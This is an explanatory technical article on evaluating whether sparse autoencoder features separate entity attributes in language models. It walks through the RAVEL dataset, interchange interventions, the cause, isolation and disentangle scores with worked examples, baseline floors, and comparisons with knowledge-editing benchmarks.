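# Entity-attribute datasets for testing whether sparse autoencoder features separate attributes

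## Sparse autoencoders and what it means to separate attributes

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each internal state as a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, in the hope that each number stands for one concept a person could name. Researchers can test this with an entity-attribute dataset, which contains facts such as that Paris is in France, that it is in Europe, and that its people speak French. If an SAE represents a city's country separately from its other attributes, a researcher should be able to use the numbers for country to make the model place Paris in Japan while still answering that Parisians speak French. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the dataset that most later tests of this kind use.

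### Activations and polysemantic neurons

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has a vector of numbers called an activation. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the main activation is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the token's embedding (the vector with which the token enters the model) and the outputs of all previous layers. Each layer reads from this sum through a linear map and adds its result back. Whatever an early layer computes about Paris can reach a later layer only through the residual stream, so it is a natural place to intervene.

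Most numbers in an activation stand for more than one thing. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic.

One explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated in very small networks. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions if each feature gets its own direction and the directions overlap a little. Because of the overlap, one active feature makes others look faintly active, but this interference does little harm when most features are off most of the time. In one experiment, the network had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were always active, it represented only the two most important.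 As the features became sparser, it began to represent the others as well.

Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues describe a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, exactly one of which is present at a time, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for only the first feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for the first two, the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favours the neuron that mixes two features.

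The residual stream has a further problem, because nothing in the architecture singles out its coordinates. One could rotate the whole stream, adjust the matrices that read from it and write to it, and get a model with identical behaviour and entirely different coordinates. (Papers in this field, RAVEL among them, often call these coordinates neurons all the same.)

### The autoencoder and its loss

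If concepts correspond to directions, and there are more directions than coordinates, then someone has to find the directions. An SAE attempts this without labels. In the standard form, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, set out before comparing newer designs, an encoder turns an activation x into a longer vector f, and a decoder turns f back into an approximation x̂ of the original:

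f = ReLU(Ex + a)

x̂ = Df + b

Here E and D are matrices, a and b are vectors of constants, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Training adjusts all four to minimise the loss

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the entries of f, weighted by λ. It pushes most of the entries to zero, and a larger λ pushes harder. Training also holds the columns of D at a fixed length, because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking f and scaling up D to match, without making f any sparser. Some later designs impose sparsity directly. For example, a TopK SAE keeps the k largest entries of f and sets the rest to zero.

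A latent is one entry of f together with its column of D. The entry gives the latent's activation on a particular token, and the column gives its direction in the model's activation space. The SAE approximates each activation as a constant plus a weighted sum of a few directions. It has many more latents than the activation has dimensions. Huang and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on the 4,096-dimensional activations of Llama2-7B, and the GPT-2 SAEs in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) have about 32,000 latents for a 768-dimensional residual stream.

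Neither term of the loss refers to concepts, so an SAE can do well on both and still be useless for interpretation. Karvonen and colleagues give the extreme case of an SAE with unlimited latents, which could reconstruct every activation perfectly using one active latent at a time. It could do this by giving each activation its own latent.

Nobody has a list of the model's true features to check the latents against, and researchers don't agree on what would belong on one. In their work on superposition, Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions of "feature" without firmly committing to any. Bricken and colleagues found no single measure of SAE quality that satisfied them, so they combined manual inspection, reconstruction error, counts of how often latents fire, and toy models in which they had planted the features.

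Facts about entities are a partial substitute for the missing list. If a model correctly completes both "Paris is in the continent of" and "People in Paris speak", it has access to both facts, and a researcher can test whether the SAE offers a way to change one answer without changing the other. But the model may not store continent and language separately. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows in advance how far a model's representations can be separated, so they compare methods on the same model and judge each by how much separation it achieves relative to the others.

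### The interchange intervention

Comparing SAEs with other methods requires an operation that works for all of them. Each method supplies a featurizer, which maps activations to another set of coordinates and back. The featurizer can be a rotation, an SAE, or, in the trivial case, a map that leaves the activation unchanged. The method then selects a feature, which is the set of new coordinates that is supposed to represent an attribute. For an SAE, this is a set of latents.

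The interchange intervention then copies the feature's values from one run of the model into another. Huang and colleagues use "Paris is in the continent of" as the base prompt, whose answer is under test, and "Tokyo is a large city" as the source prompt, which supplies the values. With an SAE, the steps are as follows:

1. Run the model on the source prompt and record the activation at a chosen layer, at the last token of "Tokyo".
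2. Encode that activation with the SAE and note the values of the latents that stand for continent.
3. Run the model on the base prompt as far as the same layer, and encode the activation at the last token of "Paris".
4. Overwrite the continent latents with their Tokyo values and leave every other latent alone.
5. Decode the result, put it in place of the original activation, and let the remaining layers run.
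6. Read off the next token.

If the model now answers "Asia", the feature carries information about continent that the model uses. The researcher then repeats the procedure with "People in Paris speak" as the base prompt. The model should answer "French", and "Japanese" would mean that the supposed continent feature also carries information about language. The cause score counts successes on the first test over many pairs of entities, and the isolation score counts successes on the second.

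Step 4 has to copy zeros as well as nonzero activations. If one latent is active on European cities and another on Asian ones, copying from an Asian city to a European one must turn the first latent off and the second on. A feature for continent therefore needs the latents for all the continents involved.

In step 5, a rotation can be undone exactly, but decoding an SAE's latents returns the original activation only if the reconstruction error is zero, as Huang and colleagues point out. In practice the error is never zero, so plain decoding disturbs the model even when no latent has been edited. One fix is to add the error back after decoding, as Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) do in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, so that any change in behaviour comes from the edited latents.

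The usual argument for taking a latent's value from a second prompt, rather than simply turning the latent up, is that no input would ever produce most of the values one might set. A model's response to an impossible state is poor evidence of how it normally works. Huang and colleagues give this reason. In *MIB*, a benchmark for several families of interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) make the same argument against adding noise or fixing parts of a model to constants. They also note that "activation patching" often covers those cruder operations too, while "interchange intervention" refers only to using values taken from a real input.

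The argument is weaker than it looks because a mixture of two real states may not be a realistic state. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this with a simple example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If the natural activations fill a disc of radius r centred at the origin, then (r, 0) and (0, r) are both natural. Combining the first coordinate of the first point with the second coordinate of the second gives (r, r), which lies r√2 from the centre and so outside the disc. A similar problem arises for every shape except a box aligned with the axes. They also measured such departures in real language models, including in plain SAE reconstructions. Some departures are harmless because later layers ignore them. Others can activate a pathway that the model never uses on ordinary text and produce the expected answer for the wrong reason.

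How often that happens is unclear. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) altered four language models by planting hidden pathways that stayed inactive on every test prompt. They then trained distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a subspace from the answers it is supposed to produce, on the altered models. In a task about gendered pronouns, 81 to 100 per cent of its successes ran mainly through planted pathways of the more visible kinds. In unaltered GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions relied on individual units behaving abnormally. In unaltered Qwen2.5-7B, however, about 30 per cent of successes on subject-verb agreement did so when Liu and Chen barred DAS from the most natural directions. Their check can also miss pathways in which each unit stays within its usual range. They did not test SAE latents, but the same concern applies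 wherever a researcher trains the choice of latents on the desired answers, since that training also selects whatever produces those answers.

### Two senses of "disentangled"

Claims that an SAE disentangles concepts can mean two different things. In the correlational sense, each latent activates for one concept and not for others. A researcher can check this by running labelled text through the model and recording the latents' activations, without intervening on the model. In the causal sense, changing a feature changes one aspect of the model's behaviour and leaves the others unchanged.

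An SAE latent can be informative about only one concept and still affect others when its activation is increased. Mueller, Lee and colleagues tested this with generated sentences labeled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject domain, using SAEs for two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. On correlational measures, most latents were informative about only one concept, although each concept was typically spread over several latents. When they increased the activation of the latent that correlated best with each concept, the target concept changed as expected, but so did many unrelated ones. Their selectivity score divides the effect on the target by the summed effects on all the values of the other concepts, so a score of 1 means that the side effects add up to the same size as the intended effect. Mean scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the SAE and the model.

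Part of this result may be due to the method, which sets each latent to five times its highest recorded activation. Interchange interventions avoid such unnatural values. Even so, the result is a good reason not to infer causal separation from clean correlations.

Entity-attribute tests measure separation in the causal sense. They are also more lenient than the original hope for SAEs, because they allow a feature to be a large group of latents. An SAE that spread "country" over two hundred latents could still pass if changing all two hundred together did not change the language.

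### From image factors to facts

The word "disentangled" comes from representation learning, the study of how networks can learn useful descriptions of raw data. Researchers in that field assumed that a few underlying factors generate each observation, and they wanted a representation in which changing one factor changes one coordinate. They tested this on artificial images. A standard example is dSprites, a dataset that shows a simple shape in every combination of type, size, rotation and position. Because the makers of the images had chosen these factors, they knew the correct factors to check a representation against, which we don't have for language models.

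Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that a method cannot achieve this goal if it sees only the data and makes no further assumptions. In the simplest case, two independent factors have the same normal (bell-shaped) distribution. If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, each new coordinate blends both factors, but the new coordinates are still independent and normally distributed. Both descriptions fit the data equally well, so collecting more data would not help identify the right one. The theorem extends this to any two or more independent, continuously distributed factors, for which infinitely many reversible remappings blend every factor into every coordinate and leave the distribution unchanged.

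They also trained more than 12,000 models, covering six methods and seven image datasets. The random seed and training settings seemed to matter more than the method, and they found no reliable way to pick out the good models without the true labels.

The theorem doesn't rule out SAEs, because they also assume that activations are sums of a few directions out of many. Sparsity can distinguish the original axes from rotated ones, because rotated coordinates blend the original ones and are usually active more often. But the sparsest description may not be the one the language model uses, and the theorem gives a reason to test this against labels.

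Factual attributes are harder to use as labels than image factors because they don't vary independently. dSprites can show any shape at any position, but no city is in both Japan and Europe, and a city's country strongly predicts its language. Mueller, Lee and colleagues note that, without extra assumptions, no method can separate two concepts that always occur together, though a few examples of one occurring without the other make separation possible in principle.

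The SAE's loss also discourages separating concepts that always appear together. Suppose two such concepts have perpendicular directions, each with strength 1. Using two latents incurs a sparsity penalty of 2, while a single latent pointing halfway between them reconstructs the same activation with a penalty of √2, about 1.41, so merging them lowers the loss. The language model may have merged them already, in which case no featurizer could separate them and remain faithful to how the model works. Huang and colleagues allow for this possibility and would count such a failure as a finding about how the model organises its knowledge.

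## How an entity-attribute dataset is built

The interchange intervention needs pairs of prompts and, for each pair, an answer that counts as success. RAVEL (Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models) supplies both. Huang and colleagues designed it around four properties they wanted an interpretability method to have. The method should be faithful (describe the model accurately) and causal (find parts of the model that affect the output). Its findings should generalize to similar inputs that the model answers correctly, and the method should isolate individual concepts.

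The dataset tests three of these properties separately. Pairs of prompts test for causal effects, held-out entities and prompts test for generalization, and the several attributes of each entity make it possible to test for isolation. There is no separate test for faithfulness. Huang and colleagues argue that a method has to follow the model's real structure to score well. That is plausible but not guaranteed, because Liu and Chen's planted pathways showed that a method can get the expected answers by a route the model doesn't normally use.

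### Entities and attributes

RAVEL has 6,828 entities of five types. A prompt template is text with a gap for the entity's name. The numbers in brackets are how many distinct values each attribute has.

| Entity type | Entities | Attributes | Prompt templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 3,552 | Country (158), language (159), latitude (122), longitude (317), timezone (267), continent (6) | 150 |
| Nobel laureate | 928 | Award year (118), birth year (145), country of birth (81), field (7), gender (4) | 100 |
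| Verb | 986 | Definition, past tense, pronunciation, third-person singular (986 each) | 60 |
| Physical object | 563 | Biological category (29), colour (12), size (4), texture (2) | 60 |
| Occupation | 799 | Duty (650), gender bias (9), industry (280), work location (128) | 50 |

Huang and colleagues took the entities and most of the values from public sources, such as the Nobel Prize website, a pronunciation dictionary and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. They wanted a mixture of factual, linguistic and commonsense knowledge.

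The attributes differ more than the table suggests. Gender has four values because the values are answers a model might give, and some prompts call for "male" or "female" while others call for "his" or "her". Gender bias records which pronoun the model tends to use after a prompt such as "The nurse left early because". It has no correct answer, and Huang and colleagues checked only that the model was consistent. For verbs, every value occurs exactly once, so a feature for past tense has to carry enough information to identify the verb, whereas a feature for continent can sort cities into a handful of groups.

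Every entity has a value for every attribute of its type, so a researcher can choose any two cities and any attribute and look up the expected answer. The 3,552 cities give about 12.6 million ordered pairs. If Vancouver had no recorded language, a researcher who copied the language feature from Vancouver to Tokyo would not know what the model should answer. Without a recorded language for Tokyo, the researcher could not check whether changing Tokyo's country had also changed its language. Complete records also keep the isolation score comparable between entities, because gaps would mean testing some cities against more attributes than others.

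The requirement rules out attributes such as "the river that runs through the city", since many cities have no river. It also favours narrow types of entity. A dataset of Nobel laureates, for example, can include award year and prize field, which most people do not have.

RAVEL differs from older datasets of facts such as CounterFact, which researchers use to test edits to a model's facts. It has several attributes per entity and ten times as many entities of each type, according to the *Dataset Card for RAVEL* on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data.

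### Attribute prompts and entity prompts

An attribute prompt mentions an entity and leaves the value of one attribute to be filled in, as in "Paris is in the continent of". An entity prompt mentions an entity without leaving a value to fill in, as in "Tokyo is a large city". The base prompt must be an attribute prompt because the test depends on how the model completes it. The source prompt can be either kind, and if it is an attribute prompt, its attribute can differ from the target attribute.

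Some attribute prompts are ordinary sentences. Others imitate JSON, a common format for storing data, and break off where the value should go:

`{"city": "Paris", "continent": "`

Huang and colleagues included this format because a model's training data may have presented many facts in that form. Both formats have zero-shot versions, which contain no completed examples, and few-shot versions, which give one or more completed examples before the entity. "City to country: Toronto is in Canada. Tokyo is in" is a few-shot prompt.

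The examples show the model what sort of answer to give. Without them, "Tokyo is in" could continue with "Japan", "Asia" or "the east of the country". Similarly, a timezone could be given as "Asia/Tokyo" or "UTC+9", and different templates require different forms. An example in one template wrongly gives the timezone of Los Angeles as America/Santiago, which is Chile's.

A model can also copy the answer from the example in the prompt instead of recalling the fact. In *mib ravel*, a set of RAVEL-style items that a user uploaded to Hugging Face, one prompt has an example that places Kuala Lumpur in Malaysia. The recorded answer for the next city, Jatai, is also Malaysia, although Jatai is in Brazil. The answers in this set look like model output rather than reference values, so the model probably copied the example. Huang and colleagues reduce such errors by keeping the entities and templates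 on which the model under study is most accurate.

The entity prompts come from a March 2022 copy of English Wikipedia, whose sentences usually give no hint of which attribute will be tested. This matters because in a model like Llama2-7B, the activation at a token depends only on that token and the text before it. In "Tokyo is in the continent of", the activation at "Tokyo" would be the same if the words after it were about language instead. In a few-shot prompt, however, the examples come first, so the model can already predict at "Tokyo" that it will need to give a country, and it may already be computing the answer. A feature copied from there could carry that answer rather than a lasting representation of Tokyo's country. A feature that works with Wikipedia sources must carry the attribute even without a hint from the earlier text.

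### One complete test item

The code that Huang and colleagues released comes with an example item, which one could assemble by hand as follows:

1. Pick a base entity, Tokyo, and an attribute to ask about, country. A template turns these into the base prompt: "city to country: Rome is in Italy. Tokyo is in".
2. Pick a source entity, Vancouver, and a prompt that mentions it. Here it is a fragment of Wikipedia: "in what is now southern Vancouver".
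3. Look up the country of each city, which gives Japan for the base and Canada for the source.
4. Pick the target attribute, whose feature the intervention will copy from Vancouver to Tokyo.

The last choice determines the expected answer. If the target is country, the model should now answer "Canada". If the target is anything else, the model should still answer "Japan".

| Feature copied from Vancouver | Expected answer to "Tokyo is in" | What the item tests |
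|---|---|---|
| Country | Canada | Cause |
| Continent | Japan | Isolation |
| Language | Japan | Isolation |
| Latitude, longitude or timezone | Japan | Isolation |

Suppose the base prompt asks for attribute A of entity E, the source prompt mentions entity E′, and the target attribute is A\*. The expected answer is the value of A for E′ if A\* = A, and the value of A for E otherwise. The example item stores both answers, so the same pair of prompts can be used with each of the six city attributes as the target. The pair tests cause when the target is A and isolation when the target is one of the other five.

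A pair is informative only if the two entities differ in the attribute that the base prompt asks about. If the base city is in Japan and the source is Osaka, the expected answer to a question about country is "Japan" whichever attribute the intervention targets, so an intervention with no effect would pass. Matching pairs are common when an attribute has few values. Texture has only two values, "hard" and "soft", so at least half of randomly drawn pairs of objects will have the same texture.

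Searching for a name to find entity prompts can return sentences about something else with the same name. In the Vancouver item, the recorded continuation of the source text begins with "Island", so the original sentence was about Vancouver Island, not the mainland city. This does no harm, because the model's activation at "Vancouver" cannot reflect a later word, and both places are in Canada anyway. Other cases are more serious, such as a source in the *mib ravel* upload on Hugging Face about a Catalan sculptor named Francesc Santacruz i Artigas. The sentence was presumably chosen because Artigas is also a city in Uruguay, but the rest of the sculptor's name comes first, so the model may well treat "Artigas" as a surname. If copying the country feature from this sentence fails to produce "Uruguay", the cause may be the prompt rather than the featurizer.

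### Later additions

In the original files, each record is keyed by the city's name, so cities that share a name can't have separate records. The newer version on Hugging Face gives every city an identification number and a link to its Wikipedia article, and has separate records for cities such as Abilene in Kansas and Abilene in Texas. It has 4,137 city records (2,041 for training, 970 for validation and 1,126 for testing), although the summary table on the same page still gives the old figure of 3,552. Most of the increase probably comes from places that share a name. Huang and colleagues hope the Wikipedia links will help other researchers add attributes.

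The new version also combines the attribute prompts and entity prompts for cities in one list of 1,211 templates, where an empty attribute field marks an entity prompt. The documentation describes all five entity types, but its loading instructions cover only cities, so anyone who wants verbs or occupations needs the original files.

Identification numbers separate the records of places that share a name, but the prompts remain ambiguous. "Alexandria is a city in the continent of" can be correctly completed with Africa, for the city in Egypt, or North America, for the one in Minnesota. The *mib ravel* upload records North America. It also gives "Colorado" as the answer for Durango after an example about Rome, and "Mexico" after an example about Rio de Janeiro. Both are reasonable because each place has a Durango, but a test that accepts only one answer will sometimes mark a correct one wrong.

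The dataset lists several languages for some cities. For Antalya, in Turkey, it lists Arabic, Kurdish and Turkish. The order appears to be alphabetical, so a researcher who accepted only the first language would reject "Turkish". Anyone using this attribute has to decide which answers to accept, and should report that decision with the scores.

### Changes that should stay put and changes that should spread

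When copying the continent feature from Vancouver to Tokyo succeeds, the model places Tokyo in North America but still in Japan, which cannot both be true. This is the desired result in RAVEL, but it would usually be a failure in research on knowledge editing, which means changing particular facts in a trained model without retraining it from scratch, often by altering a few of its weights. The edited model is meant to remain usable, so other facts should change to fit the new one.

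*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests whether editing a fact in a language model also changes the answers that depend on it. If an edit changes the British Prime Minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should change as well. Each item consists of one or more edits, three wordings of a question that depends on them, the answers before and after, and the chain of facts that leads to each answer. In one item, the edits make James Watt the creator of the film *WALL-E* and move the headquarters of his employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing. The question asks for the city where the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator has its headquarters, so the answer should change from Emeryville, the home of Pixar, to Beijing. The dataset has 9,218 items with invented edits like these and 1,868 based on real changes in the world.

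The editing methods that Zhong and colleagues tested did badly on multi-step questions. After edits with ROME, which rewrites weights in one layer, the language model GPT-J gave the new fact 88.3 per cent of the time but answered only 7.4 per cent of the multi-step questions correctly, down from 40.5 per cent before editing.

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) argue in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* that if an edit moves Rome from Italy to France, the language spoken in Rome should change too. In RAVEL, that change would count as an error, because a researcher who copies the country feature from Paris to Rome wants the model to keep answering "Italian" when asked which language is spoken in Rome.

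I don't think either standard is mistaken, because they apply to different things.

An edit is meant to last, and people will ask the edited model many kinds of questions, so its answers need to be consistent. An interchange intervention lasts for only one run, and an inconsistent answer is the clearest sign that a researcher can change an entity's country separately from its other attributes.

The two kinds of dataset overlap. Cohen and colleagues' RippleEdits dataset has six kinds of test. Four check whether an edit spreads to facts that follow logically from it, questions that combine it with facts about the new value, questions that reach the edited entity through another one, and other names for the same entity. The other two check that facts the edit shouldn't affect stay the same. For example, when an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, his existing siblings and unrelated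 facts about him should remain.

To write these tests, Cohen and colleagues took each of 54 relations and listed by hand the others that should change with it. A new mother, for example, can mean new siblings, aunts and uncles. Such lists are hard to get right. They say Prince's mother should stay the same when an edit gives him a new sibling, yet one of the logical rules they describe infers a person's mother from their sibling's mother. They also acknowledge that there is no clear way to determine automatically which facts an edit should affect.

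RAVEL needs no such lists, because every attribute except the target should stay the same. This makes it easy to generate many items, but a language that changes with the country counts as an error even if the model inferred the language from the country.

A poor score for spreading is not evidence of isolation either. Cohen and colleagues tested three editing methods on GPT-2, using only questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit. After the edit, accuracy was between 27 and 39 per cent on facts that should have changed as a logical consequence, and between 34 and 39 per cent on facts about the same entity that should have stayed the same.

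## The cause score and the isolation score

Each test item has a single expected answer, and after an intervention the model either gives it or doesn't. Huang and colleagues combine these outcomes into three scores. Let A be the target attribute, F the feature that a method has selected for A, E the base entity and E′ the source entity. A(E) is the value of A for E, so if A is country, A(Paris) is France. The scores are:

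Cause(A) = the share of interventions on F after which the model, asked for A, answers A(E′)

Iso(A) = the share of interventions on F after which the model, asked for another attribute B, answers B(E), averaged over every B other than A

Disentangle(A) = ½ [Cause(A) + Iso(A)]

The score for an entity type is the average of Disentangle over its attributes, and the overall RAVEL score is the average over the five types.

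### A worked example

Take three cities:

| City | Country | Continent | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin | Germany | Europe | German |
| Vienna | Austria | Europe | German |
| Tokyo | Japan | Asia | Japanese |

They give six ordered pairs of base and source. Suppose a method proposes a feature for country, and the model answers as follows after each copy. (These answers are invented, and a cross marks a wrong one.)

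| Base and source | Country question | Continent question | Language question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin, from Vienna | Austria | Europe | German |
| Berlin, from Tokyo | Japan | Europe | Japanese ✗ |
| Vienna, from Berlin | Germany | Europe | German |
| Vienna, from Tokyo | Japan | Asia ✗ | Japanese ✗ |
| Tokyo, from Berlin | Germany | Asia | German ✗ |
| Tokyo, from Vienna | Japan ✗ | Asia | Japanese |

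The cause score is 5/6, or 0.83. The model keeps the right continent in 5/6 of cases and the right language in 3/6, so the isolation score is their average, 0.67. The disentangle score is then 0.75.

The country feature's disentangle score is only 0.08 higher than that of a complete swap, which makes no attempt to separate attributes. Suppose a researcher replaces the base city's entire activation with the source city's, and the model then answers every question as if the prompt had named the source city. The cause score is 1. Berlin and Vienna share a continent and a language, so swapping one for the other leaves both answers correct. Two of the six pairs therefore pass on each question, which gives an isolation score of 0.33 and a disentangle score of 0.67.

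If the researcher leaves out the pairs whose values match, the feature keeps the right continent in 3 of 4 cases and the right language in 1 of 4. Its isolation score falls to 0.5, its disentangle score to 0.67, and the complete swap to 0.5.

### What trivial interventions score

The same calculation works for any dataset. Let p(A) be the chance that a randomly drawn base and source share a value of A. If a share s of the entities has a particular value, the chance that both entities have it is s², so p(A) is the sum of the squared shares. (This ignores the rule that the two entities must differ, which matters little with hundreds of entities.)

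Suppose first that the intervention changes nothing and that the model knows all the facts. Every answer is then correct for the base entity, so the isolation score is 1. The cause test succeeds only when the source happens to have the same value, which has probability p(A). Therefore

Disentangle(A) = (1 + p(A)) / 2

A complete swap has a cause score of 1, and each other attribute B stays correct with probability p(B), so

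Disentangle(A) = (1 + the mean of p(B) over the other attributes) / 2

For example, if four continents hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of the cities, p(continent) is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30, and doing nothing scores 0.65. If one continent held 90 per cent of the cities and another held 10 per cent, doing nothing would score 0.91.

Without the matching pairs, both interventions score exactly one half. More generally, an intervention that does the same thing whichever attribute is the target can average at most one half over all the attributes. For a question about country, the source's country counts as a success when country is the target, and the base's country counts as a success when another attribute is the target. No answer can be both, so the two success rates add up to at most 1, and their mean is at most one half. Keeping the matching pairs raises this limit to (1 + the mean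 of p over all attributes) / 2.

The limit applies to the average, and a single attribute can exceed it. For example, an intervention that always changes the country and never changes the continent or language would score 1 for country. If a researcher used the same intervention for the other two attributes, it would score 0.25 for each, and the average across all three would be 0.5. A high score for one attribute therefore shows separation only if the method finds a different feature for the others.

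A method has to score above one half to show any separation. It can score below one half if it makes the model give answers that are right for neither entity. In Huang and colleagues' tests on Llama2-7B, the complete swap scored 40.5 per cent on entities held out from training and 39.5 per cent on held-out prompts. By the argument above, at least 19 and 21 per cent of the answers, respectively, matched neither the base nor the source.

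The floor also falls if the test includes prompts that the model gets wrong. If a is the share of base prompts that the model answers correctly, doing nothing scores a(1 + p(A))/2. Llama2-7B was right on 94.3 to 97.1 per cent of the prompts that Huang and colleagues kept, depending on the entity type, so doing nothing would score about 47 to 49 per cent without matching pairs. In MIB, Gemma-2-2B was right on only 70.5 per cent of the RAVEL prompts. Mueller and colleagues removed the failures, but if they had kept them, doing nothing would have scored about 35 per cent on an attribute whose values rarely match.

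### Matching pairs in the published benchmarks

To interpret a benchmark's scores, a reader needs to know whether it includes matching pairs. RAVEL's formulas don't exclude them, but the detailed results imply that Huang and colleagues left them out of the cause test. For the size of physical objects, differential binary masking (DBM), which learns which neurons to copy, found a feature with an isolation score of 98.0 per cent and a cause score of 2.0 per cent, which means that intervening on it does almost nothing. Size has only four values, so p is at least 0.25, and such an intervention would have passed about a quarter of the cause tests if matching pairs had been included. RAVEL's floor is therefore one half for doing nothing. It may be higher for a complete swap, because there is no equally clear evidence that the isolation test also excludes matching pairs.

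In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues train and test on cause and isolation examples but do not say how they handle pairs whose attribute values match. Depending on the rule, making no intervention could score one half on every attribute, or noticeably more on continent, field and gender, which have few values.

MIB clearly includes matching pairs. Mueller and colleagues report one accuracy for each target attribute instead of separate cause and isolation scores. Half of the base prompts ask for the target attribute and half ask for another, so this accuracy is equivalent to the disentangle score. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, added a useful baseline to this test by copying a randomly chosen subspace between cities. A small random subspace should carry too little information to change many answers, so its score should be close to that of doing nothing.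 One can then work backwards from it to p, and from p to the score of a complete swap. The figures for Gemma-2-2B, with scores in per cent, are:

| Target | Random subspace (mean over layers) | Implied p | Predicted score of a complete swap | Measured score of a complete swap (best layer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 61 | 0.22 | 52.5 | 62 |
| Country | 50 | 0.00 | 58 | 57 |
| Language | 55 | 0.10 | 55.5 | 56 |

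The predictions for country and language are within a point of the measured scores. For continent, the measured score matches the score for doing nothing. A likely reason is that by the late layers, the model has already passed on the relevant information from the city's token, so replacing the activation there has no effect. Picking the best layer is then the same as picking whichever trivial intervention scores higher. Llama-3.1-8B fits the same pattern except on country, where the complete swap scored 53 per cent and the formula predicts 59.

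These floors affect how MIB's results should be interpreted. The best DAS score on Gemma-2-2B is 67 per cent for country, only 10 points above the complete swap, and 85 per cent for continent, 23 points above it.

Mueller and colleagues suggest that using Wikipedia sentences as sources reduces false positives, but the two cities in a pair can still share a value.

### How the scores change as the feature grows

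A feature can contain anywhere from no coordinates, which changes nothing, to all of them, which is a complete swap. As a method adds coordinates to its feature, it copies more information from the source, so the cause score tends to rise and the isolation score tends to fall.

To measure this, Huang and colleagues tested each method at three feature sizes, from about 1 per cent of the available coordinates to about half. Larger features generally had higher cause scores and lower isolation scores. If a method added coordinates without regard to what they represent, each gain in the cause score would lower the isolation score by at least as much. A method that finds the coordinates for country first can raise the cause score before the isolation score falls much. MDAS, the form of DAS that also trains for isolation, reached high disentangle scores with a feature of only about 4 per cent of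 the dimensions.

An SAE feature can contain many latents and still make only a small change to the activation. One per cent of an SAE with 16,384 latents is about 164 latents, but most of them will be zero for both cities, and copying a zero over a zero changes nothing. Plotting the cause score against the isolation score is therefore a fairer way to compare an SAE feature with a subspace than matching the number of coordinates.

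Each method requires choosing a feature size. For DAS and MDAS, Huang and colleagues tried subspaces of 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 dimensions, out of 4,096, and kept the one with the best disentangle score on validation data. For SAEs, they varied the penalty in the classifier that selects the latents, and the best setting differed between attributes. This works well when some size clearly separates the target from the other attributes. When none does, every size scores close to one half, and a small fluctuation in the score can determine whether the chosen feature changes almost nothing or almost everything.

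### What averaging hides

Both kinds of failure appear in Huang and colleagues' results. The table gives the cause score C and the isolation score I for held-out entities, in per cent, along with their harmonic mean, 2CI/(C + I).

| Method and attribute | Cause | Isolation | Mean (disentangle) | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBM, size of an object | 2.0 | 98.0 | 50.0 | 3.9 |
| SAE, language of a city | 5.0 | 91.8 | 48.4 | 9.5 |
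| DAS, past tense of a verb | 92.0 | 11.9 | 52.0 | 21.1 |
| SAE, country of a city | 70.0 | 40.4 | 55.2 | 51.2 |
| MDAS, country of a city | 65.6 | 82.7 | 74.2 | 73.2 |

The first four disentangle scores are within seven points of one another, but the features behave very differently. The SAE's language feature almost never changes the language, while its country feature usually changes the country but also disrupts most answers about other attributes. These two problems call for opposite remedies, so diagnosing the SAE requires knowing which one occurred.

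The harmonic mean is close to zero whenever either score is, so it exposes features that do almost nothing or almost everything. But it doesn't remove the floor. A researcher could flip a coin before each run to decide whether to swap the whole activation or leave it alone. This procedure separates nothing, but without matching pairs its cause score, isolation score and harmonic mean are all 0.5. Matching pairs can also inflate the harmonic mean. In the earlier example with p = 0.30, doing nothing has a harmonic mean of 0.46.

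Averaging over attributes can also hide large differences between features. On held-out verbs, DAS has a mean cause score of 52.3 per cent and a mean isolation score of 51.3, but each of its four features scores high on one measure and low on the other. The features for past tense and third-person singular have cause scores of 92.0 and 85.8 and isolation scores below 14. Those for definition and pronunciation have cause scores of 12.0 and 19.5 and isolation scores near 90. The harmonic mean of the two averages is 51.8, but the average of the four harmonic means is about 24, so it is better to compute the harmonic mean for each attribute before averaging.

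The isolation score is itself an average over the other attributes, so its sensitivity to a change in one of them depends on how many the dataset has. Suppose a country feature always changes both the country and the language, and affects nothing else. With RAVEL's six city attributes, its isolation score is 4/5 and its disentangle score is 0.9. SAEBench uses only country, continent and language for cities, so the same feature would have an isolation score of 1/2 and a disentangle score of 0.75. The scores are lower in SAEBench because language is one of two attributes in the average instead of one of five.

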